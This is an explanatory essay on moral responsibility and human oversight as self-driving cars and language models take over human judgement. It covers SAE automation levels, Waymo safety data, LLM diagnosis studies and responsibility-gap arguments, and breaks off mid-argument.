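# Moral Responsibility and Human Oversight When Self-Driving Cars and Language Models Replace Human Judgement

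## What is handed over, and what is left for people to do

Self-driving vehicles and large language models (LLMs) now do work that until recently needed human judgement. A self-driving vehicle takes over some or all of the driver's tasks, such as steering, braking and deciding when it is safe to turn across traffic. An LLM has learned from large amounts of text to produce answers, drafts or actions in response to instructions, and people use it for work once done by doctors, lawyers, clerks and advisers. Both technologies still leave work for people. Someone may have to watch the road, sign the letter or help a stuck car, and someone still has to answer for it when a person gets hurt. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether people can do these remaining jobs, and about who deserves the blame when those jobs go undone.

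### Levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators commonly describe automated vehicles using a six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale is based on the "dynamic driving task", which covers the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching for hazards, but not choosing where to go.

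| Level | SAE's name | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road, ready to act at once |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does the whole driving task under set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
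| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does the whole task under set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing, while the system is running |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does the whole task wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The important division is between levels 2 and 3. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that SAE's chart uses blue and green to separate the levels that need human supervision from those that do not. A level 2 car may keep its lane and following distance for an hour without help, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver throughout. "Driver assistance" commonly refers to everything up to level 2, although SAE uses the term only for level 1. An "automated driving system" means levels 3 to 5.

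Level 3 is awkward because the person may stop watching but remains the backup. At level 4, the vehicle has to handle its own failures. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the 2021 revision clarified the wording on this difference and added terms for remote support. This support, more commonly called remote assistance, is help that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle, usually by advising it and in some systems by driving it.

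Two details of the scale matter for arguments about blame. A level belongs to the feature that is running, not to the car, so one car can be at level 2 on a motorway and at level 0 in the next village. SAE International also assigns roles by what the designers expect of each party, regardless of what that party does, so a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". The scale therefore records what a designer has left for the person to do, but gives no evidence that a person can do it.

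Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the most visible use of level 4. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). FutureSearch quotes a company spokesperson as saying in mid-November that Waymo was providing "over half a million trips each week". Remote staff sometimes help the cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counted 161,824 such occasions in the third quarter, using data from California's regulator. That is about four for every hundred rides, or one for roughly every 200 miles driven.

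### What a language model does

An LLM produces text one fragment at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is off. They then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check. When a user types a request, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Newer systems also search the web, run programs and work through a problem at length before they answer. The basic procedure does not guarantee truth, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

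The effect on human judgement depends on how the language model is used. A professional may ask it for advice, as when a doctor requests a summary of the research on a drug or a list of diagnoses that would fit the symptoms. The doctor still makes the decision, and can check the answer against their training and the patient in the room.

A professional may also have the model draft a document for them to sign, such as a discharge letter or a legal brief. Their work then changes from writing to checking. Their signature looks the same as before, even though they may never have put the facts together themselves.

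Agents are LLMs that use tools to carry out tasks, such as sending messages, changing files and placing orders. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems as able to pursue complex goals independently over long periods. Unlike a mistake in a draft, an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it.

Advising and drafting uses have become common in medicine. In 2026, 81% of the US physicians who answered the American Medical Association's annual survey used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The survey covered AI in general, so not all of this is LLM use, but most of the tasks involve text. Becker's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* reports that 39% of physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, 30%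 for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% for draft replies to patients. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Use among the general public is far larger. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, according to the investment-research firm Sacra, and Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, a figure that Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes to the company's chief executive.

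### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated process by its relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human is in the loop when the system's decision cannot take effect until that person acts or approves. Some cars, for example, propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. A doctor who must approve an LLM's draft reply before it goes to the patient is also in the loop.

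A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Examples are the driver of a level 2 car and a programmer who follows an LLM agent's edits as they happen and can stop the run. A human is out of the loop when nobody approves or supervises the system's decisions as it makes them. Examples are a robotaxi on an uneventful street and a customer-service chatbot that answers with no staff monitoring the conversation. A system can move between these arrangements within minutes. For example, a person is briefly back in the loop when a robotaxi stops and waits for a remote worker's advice.

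These labels describe a person's position but not how much that person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a route planner to show the difference. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a destination and the software offers a single route, which the driver can reject but not otherwise influence. In endpoint action, the software offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver completes the calculation by picking one. In involved interaction, the richest version, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling" and the software asks when, with whom and with what luggage, and may end up recommending the train. Going back and forth with an LLM over a piece of writing is also involved interaction.

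The scheme does not fit the ordinary labels exactly. Chiodo and colleagues class trivial monitoring as a kind of on-the-loop supervision, but a driver who must accept the route before setting off is in the loop by the approval test. "Trivial" refers only to computation, and the power to stop a bad decision can still matter a great deal for safety. A company's assurance that there is "a human in the loop" therefore leaves out most of what is important about that person's role.

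Human factors researchers study how people perceive, pay attention, decide and make mistakes when they work with machines, including whether a person can do the task a designer has assigned. They might measure how often a level 2 driver's eyes leave the road in the second hour of a trip, or how many invented citations a tired lawyer catches in a well-written draft. These measurements matter morally. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair assignment of responsibilities must be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with that person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable assignment is expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

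### Four senses of responsibility

Disputes about automation often go wrong because people use "responsible" in different senses. Discussions usually start with the four senses that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished in 1968: role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility. All four are present in an ordinary crash without automation, such as when a van driver on a delivery round glances at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg.

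Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. Anyone who drives has to watch the road and stop at red lights, and the van driver had these duties before anything went wrong.

Causal responsibility means only that something helped to bring about the outcome. The driver's failure to brake helped cause the crash, and a worn road surface may have too, though nobody would blame the road. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By this test, a crash can have many causes, and none of them needs to be the main one.

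Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand, to reason and to control one's conduct. The van driver had this ability, but a driver having a first, unforeseeable seizure would not, and most people would stop blaming that driver once they learned of the seizure.

Someone has liability responsibility if they may rightly have to pay, or face punishment or blame. Hart applied the idea to morals as well as law, but it is clearer to use "liability" for the legal duty and "blame" for the moral judgement, because one can exist without the other. For example, the van driver's employer may have to compensate the cyclist even if its hiring, training and schedules were faultless.

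Lawyers can establish liability in several ways. Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was at fault. Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. Whether it requires proof of fault depends on the legal system and the kind of defect. The driver with the phone was negligent. If the brakes had failed because of a manufacturing flaw, the cyclist's lawyers would have turned to product liability.

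Suppose the van has a level 2 system, and the driver was relying on it to stop. The driver keeps the role and the general capacities of a competent adult, but the software is now one of the causes. If the van instead runs at level 4 without a driver, the four senses no longer all apply to any one party. The software was a cause and had a task, but it cannot owe a duty or pay damages. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be morally responsible either, because it cannot choose to act differently. Companies can bear legal duties and liability and, on the prevailing philosophical view, moral ones as well.

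Many companies may also be involved. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) imagine a car from one manufacturer that uses a second firm's digital systems and a third firm's machine learning, draws on data from other people's driving, and is subject to rules from separate agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. Each party might have a legitimate excuse, hence the worry about a "responsibility gap". They point out that the problem is not entirely new, since large bureaucracies and corporations produced the same difficulty long before they used machine learning.

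### Cars and language models compared

The engineer and former fighter pilot Missy Cummings has stressed that both technologies rely on statistical patterns in past data. Their errors affect people in different ways. At 30 miles an hour a car travels 44 feet every second, so a misjudged gap in traffic becomes a collision before a passenger could finish a warning. The person injured may be a cyclist or pedestrian who never chose to be involved with the technology.

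An LLM's error usually does no harm until someone relies on it. A false statement about a drug dose harms a patient only if a doctor or the patient acts on it, and there are normally minutes or days in which somebody could look the dose up first. A self-driving car's error rarely leaves time for such a check. Because a human decision nearly always comes between an LLM's error and the injury, people are tempted to blame the human. The contrast with cars is weaker for LLM agents, because they can act as fast as software runs and affect people who never saw the instructions.

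Driving errors are easier to see afterwards than language models' errors. California's regulator counts any contact by a robotaxi as a collision, however minor, and Hubbard reported 201 Waymo collisions in the state for the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. A misdiagnosis that began with a faulty summary may take months to come to light, if it ever does.

### Three charges of neglect

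Critics accuse the firms and public bodies that deploy these systems of neglecting oversight, accountability and design. Testing each accusation requires different evidence.

Critics of human oversight argue that deployers rely on a person to catch the machine's errors under conditions that give the person little chance of doing so. Experiments can test this by measuring how quickly drivers take back control and how many planted errors professionals find. The criticism would be wrong wherever people and machines together reliably did better than either alone.

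The accountability charge has two conflicting versions. In one, so many parties share in an automated decision that nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm. In the other, the blame falls on the nearest person rather than the one who had control. Deciding between them takes both philosophical argument about what blame requires and evidence of what courts and companies have done after real accidents.

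Critics say that engineers automate whatever software can manage and leave the rest to people, whether or not it suits human abilities. If they are right, many failures that look like a driver's or doctor's carelessness began with the system's design, and dividing the work differently would have prevented them. A defender of automation could accept much of this and still answer that human drivers and experts also injure people, perhaps more than automated systems do.

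## The case for replacing people, and what human judgement adds

### The argument from better outcomes

Defenders of automation begin with the harm that people do when they are in charge. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who drive, diagnose or decide claims cause a great deal of avoidable harm.
2. An automated system doing the same work would cause less.
3. Given two ways of doing the same work, society ought to choose the less harmful one.
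4. So society ought to replace the people.

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard took this reasoning further than most in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017). A drunk driver does wrong even when nobody gets hurt, by exposing other people to a risk that was easy to avoid. Sparrow and Howard argue that once cars can drive themselves more safely than a sober person can, driving sober will be morally wrong for the same reason, and the law should forbid it. Their argument rests on the risk to third parties such as pedestrians, who haven't agreed to it, and allows that motorists may risk their own lives. By the same reasoning, they hold that selling driverless vehicles is unethical until the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

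*Robophobia* (2022), by the law professor Andrew Keane Woods, argues that people resist the conclusion because they tolerate enormous risks from each other and almost none from machines. Woods says they often prefer a worse human decider to a better automated one, in hospitals and courthouses as well as on roads. Rejecting self-driving cars because of a single fatal crash would be an example. His concern is for the people who get hurt when a safer system stays out of use. Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, made the same complaint in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that the public has expected automated vehicles "to be flawless" while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

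Few people dispute the first premise for driving, since crashes kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States alone. But advocates often overstate it by citing a figure from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that drivers cause 94% of crashes. Missy Cummings, a former senior adviser at NHTSA, objects in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the agency meant only that the driver's error was the last event in the chain. Earlier causes may include poor lighting or a badly designed junction, which replacing the driver would not fix.

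Human drivers are also harder to outperform than the death toll suggests. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover calculates that US drivers have one fatal crash in every 3.6 million hours of driving, or 411 years of continuous driving. The toll is high because people drive so much. A system that seldom fails by the standards of ordinary software could still be far worse than a human driver.

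### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for the second premise comes from one company, Waymo. According to its *Safety Impact*, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's analysts compared the number of crashes on those miles with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

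| Crashes in which anyone was hurt | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| All types, including others | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

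For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human benchmark comes from police records and official mileage estimates. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The analysts also raise the human injury figure because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

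Waymo did this analysis itself, so an outside check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas human drivers often don't report minor damage. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand name. Sixty-four crashes of driverless Waymos met this test. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, that gave a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

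Parts of that gap have little to do with good driving. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the crashes also happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars kept to slower streets. Newer vehicles do not fully explain the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in latest-generation cars.

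The mileage figures in all of these comparisons come from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage, and its results fit the other studies. But the mix doesn't show how often a company's cars crash, and Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but warns that the federal data would not be enough to track a large expansion.

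Nobody can yet make the same claim about deaths, because fatal crashes are too rare, and Waymo does not try to. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six over the distance Waymo has covered. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance, so even a count half the human one would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer.

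A standard calculation gives the number of miles needed for a firm conclusion. If fatal failures happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving R miles without one is e^(−λR). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a company must drive enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%, so R = −ln(0.05)/λ, or roughly 3/λ. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets λ at 7.1 per billion miles, half the human rate it assumes, and doubles the answer as a safety margin. This gives about 844 million miles, or 422 million without the margin, and a single death along the way would raise either figure.

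A count of deaths would also not show who caused them. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a man in Dallas who died in August after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so a death like his would count against the company. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, even if the Waymo contributed to them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but neither side of it measures how a car affects the traffic around it.

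For injuries, the second premise is well supported for one company's cars on city streets without much snow. This is strong support for robotaxis in those cities, but weaker support for Sparrow and Howard's claim that a person who drives does wrong. The human average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, and nobody has good mileage figures for careful ones. A sober, attentive driver may be much safer than that average, and could reasonably ask to be compared with similar drivers before accepting the label "drunk robot".

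The argument also compares only two options. Automatic emergency braking leaves a person at the wheel and, by the figures Waymo quotes, prevents about half of rear-end crashes. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents around an eighth of the total. Waymo's reduction is far larger, but a city with a fixed budget would also have to consider lower speed limits, safer crossings and more buses.

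### Language models against doctors

For large language models, the most striking comparisons come from medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or model began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before committing to a diagnosis. Experienced physicians from the United States and Britain were right about 20% of the time. Microsoft's system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, reached 80% while spending less on tests. The comparison somewhat favoured the system, because the doctors were generalists, the journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty, and the rules barred the doctors from looking anything up.

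In 2025, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues expanded *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* with an experiment closer to ordinary practice, on real emergency patients in Boston. They gave an OpenAI model and two senior physicians the written records of fewer than 80 patients, as they stood at successive points in the visit. Other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which were the model's. At triage, when least is known, the model named the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the two physicians.

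OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these results are better treated as a minimum for current systems. They support the second premise for one part of a doctor's work, diagnosing from recorded facts. In the Boston experiment, someone had already examined the patient and decided what to record. No one acted on the model's answers, so the experiment could not test whether using them would have reduced harm to patients. A correct diagnosis also does not settle questions of treatment, such as whether a frail 88-year-old should have the operation.

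### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings draws a gloomier conclusion from driving and applies it to language models too. Her first lesson is that automation moves human error from operation to coding. When a driverless Pony.ai car hit a sign in 2021, there was no driver to blame, but people had written and tested the software. Such errors are harder to find because they have no effect until particular circumstances arise. They can also affect more people than a tired driver's mistakes, because a flaw in a shared program is in every car that runs it, and a flaw in a popular language model may reach thousands of surgeries on the same morning. However, a single correction can also reach the whole fleet. Waymo's record is good evidence that developers can make fewer harmful errors in total than drivers do, but it does not contradict Cummings's point about where the errors originate.

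Her second lesson is that these systems fail in ways that are hard to predict. Cars from many manufacturers have braked hard for no visible reason, and by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints of this "phantom braking" in two Tesla models. Cummings compares it to the way an LLM's answer can change when a user reorders the words of a question. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she adds that even repeating a question word for word can produce a different answer. Developers can reduce this variation, most of which comes from the step in which the software picks among likely next fragments of text. In 2023 Cummings also cited evidence that self-driving cars seemed to have rear-end collisions at about twice the human rate. Teoh and colleagues later found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars,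 although there were so few crashes that the true difference could be nil.

The fourth lesson is that these systems need maintenance as the world around them changes. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the correct laser measurements. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses can have the same problem even if its code hasn't changed. Language models also go out of date, such as when a regulator withdraws a drug or a court overturns a precedent. Web search now reduces this problem if the model searches and finds the right page.

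Cummings's fifth lesson is that a feature that makes one car safe can cause trouble for a whole city. A driverless car stops when it cannot resolve its uncertainty. This is sensible for the car, but it can hold up an ambulance behind it, and tables of injury crashes do not record such delays. She describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost contact with their control centre. The problem has continued since Cruise's robotaxi service ended. She told Physics Today that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped to wait for remote assistance and gridlocked the city. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders.

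The third lesson, the most ambitious of the five, is that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. Cummings gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that began a left turn in June 2022 and then stopped in the middle of the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius hit the robotaxi, and people in both cars were hurt. She concludes that such systems, including LLMs, cannot handle missing information or assess whether their own estimates are good enough to act on.

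Shladover would object to drawing conclusions about language models from cars. Without mentioning Cummings, he writes in Scientific American that there are "fundamental differences" between software that arranges words into sentences and machines that drive on public roads. A driving error can kill people who never chose to use the product, so driving software must be more reliable than anyone expects a phone app to be. He concludes that driving software cannot rely on machine learning alone and must also contain explicit safety rules. On this view, we can't learn much about a well-engineered car from a chatbot's mistakes, or about a chatbot from a car's safety record.

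Shladover's objection rules out inferring one technology's error rate from the other's, whether that rate is good or bad. Waymo's success is therefore no reason to trust an LLM with prescriptions. The objection applies much less to the lessons about coding, maintenance and effects on the wider system, because these would hold for almost any complex software that many people depend on. The lesson about unpredictable failure also holds, since Cummings has separate evidence of it for each technology. And the difference in stakes has narrowed since Shladover wrote in early 2024, because doctors now use LLMs for care plans and agents act without waiting for approval.

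Newer evidence counts most against the third lesson. Turning across traffic requires acting on incomplete information about what other people will do, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers at intersections is among its largest. The Boston model also did better than physicians when information was scarcest. These systems can handle a good deal of uncertainty of a familiar kind. Cummings's argument is stronger for situations that developers did not foresee, such as a street full of fire hoses or a whole city without traffic lights, where the difficulty is working out what kind of situation it is.

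### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew the classic distinction between calculation and judgement in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Calculation applies rules to given information to reach an answer. Judgement involves choosing what matters, which Weizenbaum thought people learn to do by living a human life, with a body, a family and things to lose. He concluded that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can.

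The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith revised the distinction for machine learning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning" and accepts that it can be extraordinarily powerful. He describes judgement as deliberation by someone who is committed to understanding the world correctly, cares about the difference between appearance and reality, and takes responsibility for acting well in the situation at hand. A system that reckons may produce the same answer without caring about the outcome.

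Smith's definition is hard to use as a test because no accuracy study can measure commitment. It is easier to look at what people with judgement do in their jobs and ask what is lost without them.

A taxi driver does a lot besides driving, such as waking passengers who fall asleep. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, describe how Ditto Kasendar dozed off in a Waymo on the way home from a party in Los Angeles. His six-minute ride had been over for nearly an hour when firefighters opened the door. A driver would have shouted or shaken him by the shoulder, but the Waymo had only a remote worker, who tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers before calling 911. Emergency services in Austin recorded 99 calls about such "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there.

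A person was on the line the whole time, so the robotaxi's lack of judgement does not fully explain what happened. That person could not physically shake the passenger and in many cases had no discretion, because company protocols often require a 911 call when a rider does not respond. The judgement came from the firefighters, who had to assume the worst and whose work was publicly funded. Some of those riders would probably have been more dangerous driving their own cars, which counts in the robotaxi's favour, but an argument based on better outcomes also has to count the use of fire engines.

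*Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes a case in which discretion matters more. Two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo when the company disabled the car and alerted the police. A taxi driver might have done the same, but he might also have seen that the guns were toys, told the teenagers to stop, or driven them home to their parents. Each of these responses requires the driver to judge these particular teenagers and to be willing to answer for a mistake.

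Suppose a woman loses her housing payments because she returned a form nine days late. She writes to the benefits officer to explain that she had been sleeping at the hospital beside her son, and the rules allow an exception for "good reason". Older software would have compared two dates and refused her. An LLM can read the letter, identify the reason and compare it with thousands of earlier cases, perhaps more consistently than a tired officer would. Sensitivity to context was once the standard example of what machines could not do, but it no longer separates judgement from calculation very well.

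Besides sorting letters, the officer can ring the woman and ask what happened. She can decide that the people who set the deadline cannot have wanted this result, grant an exception without precedent, and defend it to her manager. An agency could also give an LLM agent a telephone and the power to grant exceptions, but it could not make the agent stand to lose anything by getting the decision wrong. The officer's freedom also means that she may be kinder to people who write well or who remind her of her sister, and the applicants she turns away will never know that this affected her decisions.

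### Whether some decisions are owed to a person

Some philosophers and lawyers go further and reject the third premise for certain decisions. They hold that a person can have a claim to have a human decide even when a machine would be more accurate, because wronging someone is different from making an error in their case.

One version of the case for human judgement appeals to answerability, which means that others can justifiably demand an explanation of one's conduct. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, argues that a decision loses some legitimacy if no recognisable person is left to explain it, apologise for it or repair the harm, even if total welfare rises. Parks draws on the ethics of care, a tradition in feminist philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another and treats attention to a particular person's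 needs as a moral task in itself. A car that sacrificed its passenger to save more lives might cause the least harm overall and still wrong the passenger, who never agreed to it.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a more political version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant, and knows what prison would mean. Software that predicts reoffending will never be sentenced, however accurate its predictions are.

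The lawyer Aziz Huq replies in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the case for such a right is weaker than it looks, and that people may be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine. Human decisions are often opaque too. A tired judge may not know why he refused bail, and the reasons he gives can be rationalisations. People are also owed accurate decisions. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 10 in every 100 valid claims for help with rent, and software wrongly refuses 4. Keeping the officers would then deny the money to six more families in every 100, and it would be strange to tell those families that being refused by a person showed them more respect.

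Huq's reply is strongest where people mainly want the right answer. Someone with a shadow on a lung scan wants to know whether it is cancer, and has little reason to prefer a less accurate reader because it is human. The claim to a human decision hardly arises on the road, since a pedestrian who is run over is treated no better if the driver is a person. The claim has more force when the decision judges someone's conduct, as a criminal sentence does, or depends on a rule's purpose, as with the late housing form. Even then, a person with the time and authority to hear an appeal and reverse the machine could provide much of what Parks asks for, and some laws already give people a right to such a review. The agency could let software grant the clear cases and reserve every refusal for an officer. That would keep most of the gain in accuracy and let the woman with the late form explain her case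 to a person.

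## Whether automated decisions leave no one responsible

### Matthias's argument

Requiring a person to make or review a decision also gives people harmed by it someone to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that some automated decisions leave no one responsible. He begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility between a device's user and its maker. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. An operating manual also helps divide responsibility, because it tells buyers what the device will do and so gives them control over it.

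Learning machines upset this arrangement, because neither side can say in advance what the device will do. In outline, the argument is:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they could influence it (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, of the risk (the knowledge condition).
2. For some outcomes of a learning system, neither its makers nor its users meet both conditions.
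3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So for some outcomes nobody deserves blame.

An outcome for which no one is responsible is a "responsibility gap" if it also seems to call for blame. A barn fire started by lightning is not one, because it doesn't seem to call for blame.

Matthias spends most of the paper on step 2. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction, so she can find any error and is responsible for it. In a neural network, the knowledge is spread across numbers that nobody can read directly, so the designer can only test the system and observe its behaviour. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error during use, and they can't improve without making mistakes. Matthias imagines an office lift that has learned the building's traffic but leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The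 makers might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but they could not have predicted this wait. In a more serious example, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

Today's systems fit this description only partly. Developers usually fix the network in a robotaxi or a large language model before release, so it does not retrain itself while driving or talking with a user. But they still can't predict its behavior by inspecting it, and it will have to handle far more situations than anyone can test, from an articulated bus to an oddly worded question about a drug.

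### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007) used similar reasoning to reach a much harsher conclusion in *Killer Robots*, ten years before he and Howard compared human drivers to drunk robots. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

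The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army about the system's limits, and a system that learns from experience can act in ways they neither intended nor foresaw. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. But artillery does not choose its targets, and the more the weapon really chooses its own, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

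Matthias had said little about the remaining candidate, the machine itself. Sparrow argues that only something that can be punished can deserve blame, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to matter morally, so that if we punished the machine and then found it innocent, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it. No existing weapon is close to meeting this condition. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their officers do not control them but too immature to be blamed.

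He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be able to accept responsibility for each death. An army owes its enemies and their families at least that much. If no one can accept responsibility, the army wrongs the dead, and holding the officer responsible anyway would be unfair to the officer.

This last step does not apply to roads. Soldiers kill on purpose, whereas a transport department that permits robotaxis isn't trying to kill anyone, and every country already tolerates fatal accidents in which nobody was at fault. Matthias also accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a NASA technician loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm and society bears the cost. A responsibility gap on the roads would therefore be one drawback to weigh against the injuries prevented, so Sparrow can consistently oppose the weapons and favour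 the cars.

### Blame for taking a risk

Critics of steps 1 and 2 ask what a person has to control to be responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure. Most people would still hold her responsible, because she knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive.

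Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, makes the point more precisely. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

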